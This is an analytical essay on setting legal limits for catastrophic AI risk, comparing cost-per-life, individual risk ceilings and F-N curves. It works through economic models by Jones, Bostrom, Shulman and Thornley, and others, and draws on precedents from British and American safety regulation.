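Amodei's November essay outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on speed, and control over the overall pace of frontier development. The limits on speed are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. He suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and he would let the government block risky training.

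A waiting period is easy to enforce because officials can check dates without estimating any risk, and the delay gives evaluators time to find problems. But it sets no limit on risk. After the 90 days, a developer whose model has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe has met the requirement, just like one whose model has a 1 in 10 million chance. The power to block training could make up for this, but only if somebody decides how much risk makes training "risky".

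Amodei writes that good choices can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. So there must be some level of risk he would refuse to accept, but a regulator can't tell from the word "safely" what that level is. He rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

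A law that lets the government block models must also specify what the government has to prove first. It could require the government to show a court that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

The word "imminent" would exclude many of the risks that worry people most. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people by 1 percentage point. That adds 10,000 expected deaths a year, but in 99 years out of 100 the model causes no epidemic, so a government lawyer would struggle to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was about to occur. A court might read the word more broadly, to mean that the risk itself is already present, but a developer's lawyers would surely dispute that reading.

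Who has to prove the case may matter even more than the wording. Suppose the law did set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, and the best evidence put a model's risk anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. Nobody could prove whether the risk was above or below the limit, so the developer couldn't release the model if it had the burden of proof, and the government couldn't stop the release if the burden fell on it instead. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic puts the burden on developers, who it says should make "a strong argument" that their models are safe.

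## What price per life does a limit on AI risk imply?

Suppose a government makes AI developers adopt safeguards that cost $1 billion a year. The safeguards lower the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people by 1 in 10,000, so they save an average of 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 lives a year, at a cost of $10 million per life. In general, if a measure costs C a year and lowers the yearly probability of a disaster that kills N people by d, the cost per life saved is C ÷ (d × N).

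A limit on risk implies a price because developers must keep paying for safeguards until they meet it. Suppose the chance of the epidemic starts at 1 in 1,250 a year, and each halving costs another $1 billion a year:

| Yearly chance before | Yearly chance after | Lives saved per year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 2,500 | 400 | $2.5 million |
| 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 5,000 | 200 | $5 million |
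| 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 50 | $20 million |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 25 | $40 million |

A regulator who values a life at $14.2 million should set the limit at 1 in 10,000, because the next halving costs $20 million per life. If smaller steps are possible, the regulator should keep tightening the limit until the cost of a further small cut in the chance, divided by the size of the cut, equals the value per life times N. In this example, the regulator should spend up to $14.2 million to cut the chance by another one in a million.

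If the epidemic would kill ten million people instead, every step saves ten times as many lives. The regulator should then keep tightening the limit to 1 in 80,000, because the last halving costs $8 million per life saved and the next would cost $16 million. If the regulator tightened the limit continuously rather than by halves, ten times as many deaths would make it exactly ten times stricter. This is the Hong Kong slope of −1, and it follows from counting every death equally, without catastrophe aversion.

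An outsider can also work backward from the limit to the value of a life, as with the county's guard rails. A government that sets its limit at 1 in 20,000 acts as if a life were worth between $20 million and $40 million. Calculating this requires knowing the cost of safeguards as well as the limit. If safeguards became ten times cheaper and the limit stayed the same, the implied value would drop to between $2 million and $4 million, although nobody had changed their mind about what a life is worth.

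### Why the usual value fails for large risks

Regulators can't simply scale up the value of a statistical life (VSL) to large risks, because nobody can pay more than they own. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) points out that at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Average output per person in the United States is about $85,000 a year.

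An earlier paper by the same economist, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, contains a formula that shows where the scaling breaks down. One version of it scores a year of life as 7 − 1/c, where c is a person's consumption divided by today's average. Being dead scores 0 and an average year today scores 6. Even infinite consumption would score only 7. One can then ask what share of consumption an average person would give up every year, for life, to escape a one-time risk of death:

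| Risk avoided | Payment if the VSL is scaled up | Payment under Jones's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 300% | 75% |
| Certain death | 600% | 86% |

Scaling up works well for a 1 percent risk, but it exaggerates the payment fourfold for a 50 percent risk.

It errs in the other direction when people are asked to accept a risk in exchange for money. Under the same formula, an average person would need three times their current consumption to accept a 10 percent chance of death. No amount would persuade them to accept a chance above 1 in 7, because even infinite consumption can't raise the score above 7. Yet the same person would pay only 46 percent of their consumption to avoid a 1 in 7 chance. Asking what people would accept and asking what they would pay give nearly the same value for small risks, but for large ones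 a regulator has to choose. If a company is imposing the risk, it seems fairer to ask what people would accept.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) applies only when a measure changes each person's risk by a small amount, but the disaster itself can be one that would kill many people. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 cuts each person's risk by the same amount, which is well within the range where the VSL applies. At $14.2 million per life, the safeguard would be worth $142 a year to each American, or about $47 billion a year to all 330 million.

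### Trading growth against extinction

Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. A year of life is currently worth about six times a year's consumption, so the 1 percent chance is as bad as losing about 6 percent of consumption. The 10 percent gain is larger, so in this model people should use the AI.

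They should not use the AI forever. As people get richer, an extra dollar does less for them, but an extra year of life is as good as ever, so they will give up more dollars for it. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, people should use the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a 33 percent chance of extinction. If it is worth a quarter as much, they should stop after four and a half years, which makes them 57 percent richer and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the AI brings a 2 percent chance of extinction each year instead of 1 percent, they should never start, because the risk is as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption and the gain is still 10 percent.

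A second model has a single extinction risk at the moment people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking:

| Value of a dollar to someone twice as rich | AI raises growth to 10% | AI gives infinite consumption | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a half | 35% | 93% | 57% |
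| A quarter | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| An eighth | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, infinite wealth barely changes the answer, but longer lives change it a lot. With a 1 percent death rate and Jones's 1 percent discount rate, a person can expect 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 more discounted years of life. Halving the death rate raises this to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years. A 25 percent risk of immediate death would bring the 67 years back down to 50, so the longer life alone justifies a risk of up to that size.

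Even the strictest cutoff, 1.9 percent, is more than 6,000 times the 3-in-a-million risk that Arthur Compton would accept for the atomic bomb. One reason is that the model compares only risky AI now with no AI ever. A government could also wait until the AI is safer, and Jones says waiting may be best for as long as the risk can still fall. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extended the first model to include growth without AI and pauses for safety work, and found that this weakens the case for accepting high risks. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, but acknowledges that many people would want to be more careful.

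The percentages would therefore make poor legal limits. The model is more useful for showing what the disagreement is about. Someone who expects AI mainly to make people richer should accept little risk, while someone who expects it to cure most diseases could reasonably accept much more.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate what a planner would pay to eliminate the risk of an AI catastrophe. Even when the chance of doom is only about 1 percent, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of all consumption every year, forever. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from their figure, because whether spending more is worthwhile also depends on how much risk the money would remove.

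Jones's 2025 paper tries to include this. It starts from Covid-19, which threatened about 0.3 percent of the population and led Americans to give up nearly 4 percent of a year's output. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Jones's main assumptions are:

- AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction about ten years from now.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
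- Spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, Jones finds that optimal spending is 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Counting future generations as a group the size of today's population raises optimal spending to 29.5 percent. Jones also ran ten million simulations with varying assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of output a year, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

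The 15.8 percent doesn't fit the paper's value of life. At $10 million per life, cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person. Spending 15.8 percent of $85,000 each year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, or $40 million per life saved. The equations seem to use ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but only one year's to calculate what people give up. If both calculations used ten years, saving a life would cost at least $16 million even with the first dollars spent, and it would be best to spend nothing. The averages from the simulations are probably too high for the same reason.

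This isn't a good argument against spending on AI safety, because the assumption about what money can buy is very pessimistic. If spending 1 percent of a year's output, instead of all of it, removed half of the removable risk, it would cost $850 per person to cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. That would be $340,000 per life saved, which is cheaper than most safety regulation.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, are far more optimistic about what money can buy. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, they calculate that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance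 of dying in a car accident. They propose a package of measures costing up to $400 billion over the decade, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens and research on AI safety.

They assume that the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and test it as the US government might test a road safety rule:

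1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package cuts each American's risk by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range when they wrote, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting at 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

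Without discounting, the package costs $2.2 million per life saved. The benefits are 20 times the cost using the department's central value at the time, $11.8 million per life, a 3 percent discount rate, and a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on future generations.

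The result depends on the assumption that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On Shulman and Thornley's most cautious figures, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.062 points, or about 1 in 1,600. At Jones's baseline, a cut of 0.1 points would cost Americans around $9 trillion, more than 20 times what Shulman and Thornley expect the package to cost. They defend their assumption by imagining many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and arguing that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This seems plausible, but it restates the assumption without giving much evidence for it.

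Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, which Shulman and Thornley think would be worthwhile just to avoid another Covid-19. They allow at most $10 billion for AI. Using the same cautious figures, the AI spending would be worth its cost if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000 over the decade, which makes it easier to justify than the package as a whole.

They also count only American lives. A measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points fails their cautious test for the United States alone, but a group of countries could share the cost and all benefit. A country that sets its own limit on AI risk by weighing its costs against only its own citizens' lives will make the limit too loose, because most of the people who would die in a global catastrophe live elsewhere.

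### Lives lost by waiting

A strict limit can also cause deaths by delaying useful AI. If AI would prevent a million deaths a year, a limit that delays it by a year leads to a million deaths that AI would have prevented. To save, in expectation, as many of the eight billion people alive today, the delay must cut the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 8,000 (1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000).

The answer depends mostly on how good the delayed AI would have been. About 170,000 people die every day, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, or 62 million a year:

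| Share of all deaths that AI would prevent | Lives lost per year of delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 62,000 | 1 in 129,000 |
| 1% | 620,000 | 1 in 12,900 |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 1 in 1,290 |
| All | 62 million | 1 in 129 |

Counting years of life instead of lives can make the requirement easier to meet. If the million patients would each have gained ten years, they lose ten million life-years to the delay. Extinction would take about 40 years from each of eight billion people, so cutting its probability by 1 in 32,000 is enough. Giving any weight to future generations also lowers the requirement.

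Dario Amodei proposes a 90-day wait between much stronger models. If AI prevented a million deaths a year and the wait delayed every medical advance by 90 days, about 250,000 more people would die. To save as many lives on average, the wait would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 1 in 32,000. That seems achievable if evaluators use the time to find serious faults. If developers simply leave the model on a server, the wait would save no lives.

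A government can avoid much of this loss by choosing what to delay. A rule that keeps a model from helping strangers design pathogens needn't stop a hospital from using it to read scans. If one company has to hold back a model while an equally good one is already on sale, patients lose little, but the delay may not make anyone much safer.

### Bostrom's case for taking the risk

Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The paper considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below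 97 percent.

This is the most extreme number in the paper, and it depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the cutoff would be 33 percent. Discounting also changes the cutoff, which is about 44 percent with 1,400 years and a discount rate of 3 percent.

A more realistic version lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. From Bostrom's formula for the best launch date, one can work out a risk threshold. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the death rate after it, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. People should launch once the risk falls to

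(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 1/40, or 2.5 percent. If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the risk threshold for launch is 19 percent. At that level of risk, another year of work would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2 percent of people would die that year who would have survived the launch.

The death rate of 2.5 percent is too high for this purpose. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 percent of the population a year. People have 40 years left on average, but relatively few of them die in the next few years, so a short delay costs fewer lives than the model assumes. This makes a large difference to the threshold:

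| Share of remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Launch at this risk, with 2.5% of people dying each year | Launch at this risk, with 0.8% dying each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 40% |
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.3% |

If the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, Bostrom's formula gives a recommended wait of eight months. With the actual death rate, the wait would be close to a decade, even after accounting for the rise in the death rate as people alive today age.

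Bostrom then adds discounting, better quality of life and risk aversion, and most of the resulting delays are still short. In the more detailed models, safety research speeds up once developers have a system they could deploy, because they can run tests on that system. It is then often best to reach that stage quickly and pause for a few months or years before deployment. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that the models don't justify any particular policy, and that a badly designed pause could move AI development into military programs or less careful countries, or become permanent.

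In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, replaces what people want with a calculation of how long and how well they would live, and doesn't mention consent. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replies that considering only existing people may be one part of a more plausible view, so it is worth working out separately. He also agrees that people have other preferences, such as concern for their children, which is a reason to wait longer, and for their parents, which is a reason to hurry.

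Bostrom's reply about future generations is reasonable, since the paper's subtitle says it is about existing people. But anyone using the paper's thresholds to set policy would also have to count future generations, which would make the thresholds much lower.

The objections about preferences and consent are stronger. Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, so he counts each additional year slightly less than the one before. If future years are not also discounted, the coin flip is no longer worth taking under this adjustment, but a 90 percent chance of death in exchange for 1,400 years still is. Very few people would take that gamble. Despite its many faults, the VSL is based on choices that people make about their own safety.

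A heart patient can also refuse surgery, whereas a company that launches superintelligence exposes everyone to the risk, whether or not they consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree first. No existing institution could hold such a vote, but a legislature can at least set a limit in public, so that a company doesn't decide alone.

### Can expensive rules kill people?

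Some economists argue that an expensive regulation can cause a few deaths by making everyone slightly poorer, because people with less money spend less on doctors, medicine and safe cars. If the regulation costs enough per life saved, it causes more deaths than it prevents.

Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, a working paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, put this point at about $99 million per life saved. Their calculation has three steps:

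1. Americans spend between 10.9 and 17.8 percent of their income on health care, and this spending changes by about 0.7 percent when income changes by 1 percent. Someone who loses $100 therefore spends between $7.63 and $12.46 less on health.
2. People buy health care until the last $9.4 million they spend together saves one statistical life, because that was the official VSL in 2015.
3. Losing one life therefore takes an income loss of between $9.4 million ÷ 0.1246 = $75.4 million and $9.4 million ÷ 0.0763 = $123.2 million. The midpoint is $99.3 million.

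With the Department of Transportation's current value of $14.2 million, the range would be $114 million to $186 million.

Congress required American railroads to install positive train control, at a net cost of $13 billion. Using the original midpoint and ignoring inflation, that cost would lead to about 131 deaths, well above the equivalent of 79 deaths that the system prevents.

The argument caused a scandal when officials first used it in 1992. OMB suspended its review of a proposed OSHA rule on air contaminants in construction and shipping because its analysts thought the rule might cause more deaths than it prevented. Congress called two of them to testify. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, objected that the analysts had relied on a correlation between income and health without showing that one caused the other.

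That objection was fair, because poor health lowers people's incomes and education affects both health and income. Some studies avoid the problem by looking at people who became richer by luck, and their results are mixed. One study of Swedish lottery winners found that wealth had no effect on adult deaths. A change in American pension rules led to more deaths among the retirees who received more money. Broughel and Viscusi reply that many of these studies are too short and leave out children, for whom family income may matter most. They also say that their method doesn't need the correlation, because it starts from the VSL and what people spend on health.

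But that method assumes that the last dollar of health spending saves lives at the rate the VSL implies, which may not be true. Broughel and Viscusi cite a study that found expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance program for low-income people, saved lives for at most $867,000 each. If regulation reduced spending on care that effective, the cutoff would be closer to $9 million than $99 million. If the lost spending would have done nothing for people's health, there would be no cutoff.

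The published estimates vary accordingly. *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria* (Viscusi, 1994) gave a range of $30 million to $70 million, and Broughel and Chambers have since calculated $38.6 million in 2019 dollars. Their *Federal Regulation and Mortality in the 50 States* (2021) looked for the effect directly and found that 1 percent more federal rules raised an index of deaths by 0.53 to 1.35 percent. If the index tracks the death rate, 10 percent more rules would cause at least as many American deaths each year as all accidents did in 2014, which is very hard to believe.

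The cutoff of $99 million per life saved also adds little to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because any rule that passes the usual test of $14.2 million per life saved also passes this one. Viscusi makes this point in "Efficient Risk Regulations Do Not Increase Risks", an essay named in The Regulatory Review's *The Value of the Value of a Statistical Life* (2020). The cutoff is mainly useful when the law forbids an agency to weigh costs against benefits but lets it ask whether a rule will save lives overall.

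*Important question*, an article from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, applies the argument to AI. It uses a cutoff of $75 million, so a rule that costs $1 billion leads to about 13 deaths. The article supposes that the rule also saves 50 people after five years. It then assumes that businesses would have invested $750 million of the money at a return of 7 percent a year, while the cutoff rises by 2 percent a year. It concludes that the deaths will outnumber the lives saved after about ten years, but on those figures it would take more than 30.

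The method's treatment of time is a more serious problem than its arithmetic. The article assumes that lost investments grow at 7 percent but doesn't discount deaths that are decades away. The lost investments will therefore eventually outweigh any fixed number of lives, so every rule that saves people only once would fail the method's test, however many it saves. This is the same kind of absurdity as the Keeler-Cretin paradox.

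The article is right that many AI rules save no lives because they have other purposes, such as preventing discrimination. If spending causes deaths by lowering incomes, these rules all kill people, but so does every other expense that saves no lives, including courts and public parks. This is a reason to keep such rules cheap, but it has little bearing on rules against catastrophes. Suppose safeguards against an AI catastrophe cost $10 billion a year. At one death per $99 million spent, they would lead to about 100 deaths a year. They would save more people than that if they cut the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people by more than 1 in 10,000, or the yearly chance of extinction by more than 1 in 80 million. If they also delayed medical advances that would save a million people a year, each week of delay would lead to nearly 200 times as many deaths as a year of spending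 on the safeguards.

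## What would consistency require of AI regulators?

A government that wants to treat AI like other dangers could aim for at least four kinds of consistency. It could spend the same amount for each additional life it saves, keep each person's risk below the same ceiling, apply the same F-N curve to every hazard, or decide every case by the same procedure and for the same reasons. These approaches lead to very different limits for AI, and the first two can conflict.

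### Four things to keep the same

A regulator that uses a single price per life tightens the limit on each AI hazard until saving one more person would cost more than that price. The limits then differ because some hazards are cheaper to guard against than others. Economists and finance ministries tend to favor this approach. According to the UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance*, wider use of evidence-based values for preventing a death would lead to more safety work in some areas and less in others.

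*Pricing lives for corporate and governmental risk decisions* recommends that companies also use the official value of a statistical life. Carmakers rarely weigh costs against risks systematically, perhaps because juries have imposed huge punitive damages on companies that put a value on deaths. The paper proposes legal protection for companies that use the official value. AI developers have a similar reason to keep numbers out of their safety frameworks, so the same protection might make them more willing to state how much risk they accept.

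Setting the same ceiling on every individual's risk appeals to people who care most about fairness. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the 2001 account by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, of how it makes decisions, traces such ceilings to the idea that everyone has "unconditional rights to certain levels of protection". But a ceiling does little about AI hazards that threaten people everywhere. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills a million people somewhere in the world. The average person's risk is 1 in 8 million, well below the 1 in a million that HSE considers broadly acceptable. The ceiling would require no action, even though such epidemics would kill an average of 1,000 people a year.

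An F-N curve would be much stricter. HSE regards a large industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Extended to a million deaths, that limit becomes 1 in 100 million a year with a slope of −1, or 1 in 2 trillion with a slope of −2. Either might appeal to people who think large accidents deserve special attention, but HSE based its figure on the installations at Canvey Island, which ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. It warns that the figure may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, so there is little reason to expect it to suit AI. A regulator who borrowed another industry's curve could get a very different limit.

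Regulators who apply the same procedure and reasons to every hazard have more room to set different numbers. In 1993 four young people died while canoeing in Lyme Bay, on the English coast. After a public consultation, the government introduced licensing for companies that run adventure activities, although few people had died before and licensing was normally reserved for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. HSE explains that the public expects a very high standard of care from organizations that take young people on adventures. That is a legitimate reason, but a consistent regulator would have to apply it to every such organization. A regulator who values preventing deaths from AI twice as highly because the victims didn't consent would also have to do so for deaths from air pollution, since those victims didn't consent either.

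Safety engineers already share a procedure called the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 and that they have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Researchers have begun to write them for frontier AI, but mostly to argue that a finished model is safe to release. Aerospace engineers base their safety cases on the decisions they made throughout an engine's design, with testing as only one step. An AI developer that followed their example would start before training, for instance by explaining how its choice of training data limits what a model learns about weapons.

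This is good advice, but following the same procedure doesn't guarantee the same protection. Two regulators could read equally careful safety cases, and one could accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster in its industry while the other accepts only 1 in a million. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided.

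### Equal protection or equal prices

Suppose AI could help someone kill everyone in either of two cities, each with a million residents. One, on an island, faces an engineered pathogen, and the other, on a river, faces a cyberattack on the dam upstream. Each attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. Safeguards could lower either chance to 1 in 10,000, reducing average deaths in that city from 1,000 a year to 100.

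| | Island city | River city |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of safeguards | $1 billion | $50 billion |
| Lives saved per year | 900 | 900 |
| Cost per life saved | $1.1 million | $56 million |
| Required by a ceiling of 1 in 10,000? | Yes | Yes |
| Required at a price of $12 million per life? | Yes | No |

A regulator who applies the price leaves people in the river city with ten times the risk of people in the island city, only because dams are harder to protect. A regulator who applies the ceiling pays 50 times as much per life in the river city. If the government could spend that $50 billion on other measures at $12 million per life, it would save about 4,200 people instead of 900.

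Assessing safeguards in smaller steps can narrow the gap. Suppose the first $5 billion would halve the river city's risk, to 1 in 2,000, and the other $45 billion would bring it down to 1 in 10,000. The first step saves 500 lives at $10 million each, so a regulator willing to spend $12 million per life saved would require it. The remaining safeguards save 400 lives at $112.5 million each, so the same regulator would not require them. The river city's residents would still face five times the risk of the island city's.

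### A ceiling with a price below it

HSE combines the two approaches by setting a fixed ceiling on risk and applying the ALARP test below it. It also considers whether companies use good technology, but rejects this as the only test because furniture makers would then need factories as clean as those that make medicines. In 2025, HSE said it was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

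In the river city, the combined rule works well if the ceiling is 1 in 2,000 or looser. Weighing costs against benefits already brings the risk down to 1 in 2,000, so the regulator never has to spend more than $12 million per life to meet the ceiling. If the ceiling is 1 in 10,000, the regulator must spend $112.5 million per life to save the last 400 lives, as it would if the rule set no price on a life.

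A combined rule therefore resolves the conflict only when the price alone would bring every hazard below the ceiling. This seems to be usual in Britain, where HSE says its ceilings "rarely bite". Its ceiling for workers is a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of death, while the actual rate in construction was about 1 in 21,000 in 1999–2000. Such a ceiling can still be useful, because companies often overestimate what safeguards will cost and the ceiling limits how much this can weaken protection.

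A stricter ceiling shifts the disagreement to where the ceiling should be. Koessler and colleagues point out that although regulators often ignore benefits when applying a ceiling, they should always consider them when setting one. So a regulator who chooses a ceiling first still has to decide what protecting the river city is worth.

How strongly the regulator favors safety below the ceiling can matter just as much. If costs must be three times the benefits to count as grossly disproportionate, the regulator pays up to $36 million per life saved and still leaves the river city's risk at 1 in 2,000. If the factor is ten, it pays up to $120 million and must complete the risk reduction there.

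When no safeguard can bring a hazard below the ceiling, HSE would ban the activity unless there are "exceptional reasons" to keep it. For an AI model that might also cure diseases, regulators would still have to weigh the benefits against the risks to decide whether the reasons are exceptional.

### What should AI be consistent with?

A regulator who settles on a single price still has to choose it. Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people by 1 in 10,000, and so saves 100 lives a year on average. Three possible prices justify very different amounts of spending:

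| Price per life | Basis | Justified spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Roughly what some cheap car safety rules cost | $100 million |
| $12 million | About what US agencies say a statistical life is worth | $1.2 billion |
| $165 million | What positive train control cost American railroads | $16.5 billion |

The official value has the advantage of resting on evidence about what people would pay for their own safety. Shulman and Thornley argue that this makes it democratically acceptable, because a policy based on it rarely asks citizens to pay much more than is in their own interest. By contrast, they argue, a policy that gave overwhelming weight to future generations could justify deep cuts to pensions and medical care, and voters would probably reject it. They also expect their package of measures against catastrophes to save American lives more cheaply than many transport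 and environmental rules. If they are right, people who accept those rules have no reason to reject the package as too expensive.

The case for matching actual spending is that the official value leaves out some of what people care about. Most people care whether strangers live, and many care who caused a death. Elected legislators can weigh these concerns, which a study of wages can't measure. An American railroad could reasonably ask why Congress made it spend $165 million per life if an AI company may stop at $12 million.

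What governments have spent to save lives is a poor guide to what they think a life is worth. Adopting a cheap car safety rule shows only that a government values a life at no less than the rule's cost per life saved, so it is no reason to reject an AI safeguard that costs $5 million per life. Only decisions to reject a measure can show that a price was too high, and those decisions imply different limits.

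The response to Covid-19 is also a poor precedent. On the figures Jones uses, Americans gave up about $3,400 of output each. If that sacrifice prevented about as many deaths as occurred, it cost roughly $1.1 million per life saved. Nobody knows how many deaths it prevented, and Jones says there is little sense that the amount of output given up was optimal.

The $165 million figure comes from a single law Congress passed after a deadly crash. Legislators' decisions do not follow a consistent higher threshold. If they had repeatedly required measures that cost $50 million per life and rejected only more expensive ones, that would be good evidence that the official value is too low. HSE says that the cost of preventing a death through a particular measure may reasonably differ a great deal from the value it uses in its analyses. The official value is therefore the better starting point, and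 a regulator who wants to spend more per life on a particular hazard should say how much more and why.

Whose lives to count can matter more than which of these prices to use. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so if the disaster could strike anyone, the safeguard would save about four American lives a year and 96 others. At $12 million per life, it is worth about $1.2 billion a year if regulators count everyone, and about $50 million if they count only Americans. Those values differ by a factor of 24, while the prices of $12 million and $165 million differ by a factor of 14. There is a precedent for counting everyone. Shulman and Thornley note that the Biden administration included harm to foreigners when it estimated the damage from carbon dioxide.

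Some people would also put a different price on a life when the chance of disaster is extremely small. The legal scholar Richard Posner did this when analyzing particle accelerators that might conceivably destroy the Earth, because what people will pay to avoid a risk doesn't rise in proportion to its probability. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about lawsuits to stop such experiments, objects that a life doesn't become less valuable because it is less likely to be lost. That seems right, since people have so much trouble with tiny risks in surveys.

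At $5 million each, the six billion lives counted in *The Black Hole Case* are worth $30 quadrillion. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* proposes that the yearly chance of such a disaster should be far below 1 in a quadrillion, while acknowledging that this limit might be too strict under some cost-benefit analyses. Even at 1 in a quadrillion, the average loss would be $30 a year, so the proposal would forbid an experiment with benefits of $31 a year. Counting 100 trillion future people equally would raise the average loss to about $500,000 a year, which is still small for a major experiment.

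### Consistency among AI hazards

An AI company can be consistent in how it treats biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, even if its risk limits are unrelated to those in aviation or nuclear power. This kind of consistency is easier to achieve because a company can move engineers and computing power from one AI hazard to another. The usual argument for equal prices therefore works better within an AI company than between industries.

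Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds in a common unit would help a company spread its safety effort consistently, because it could set the same level for every hazard. Stelling and colleagues likewise recommend that a company state the most risk it will accept in each area, and say the amount can be the same across areas.

Koessler and colleagues then qualify their own argument. A company could get the same benefit just by estimating each risk and allocating its effort accordingly, without setting any thresholds. They are right, and equal thresholds can even direct effort to the wrong place. Suppose a company sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for each of two attacks that would kill a million people:

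| | Attack on the power grid | Attack with a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance now | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Yearly chance after more safeguards | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Lives saved per year | 25 | 25 |
| Cost per year | $500 million | $50 million |
| Cost per life saved | $20 million | $2 million |
| Required by the limit? | Yes | No |

The equal limits make the company spend $500 million on the power grid, although it could save as many lives from the pathogen for a tenth of the money. To notice this, the company needs to know what its safeguards cost as well as how large the risks are. Still, as Koessler and colleagues note, thresholds make it harder to ignore a worrying estimate or to decide afterward that it was acceptable.

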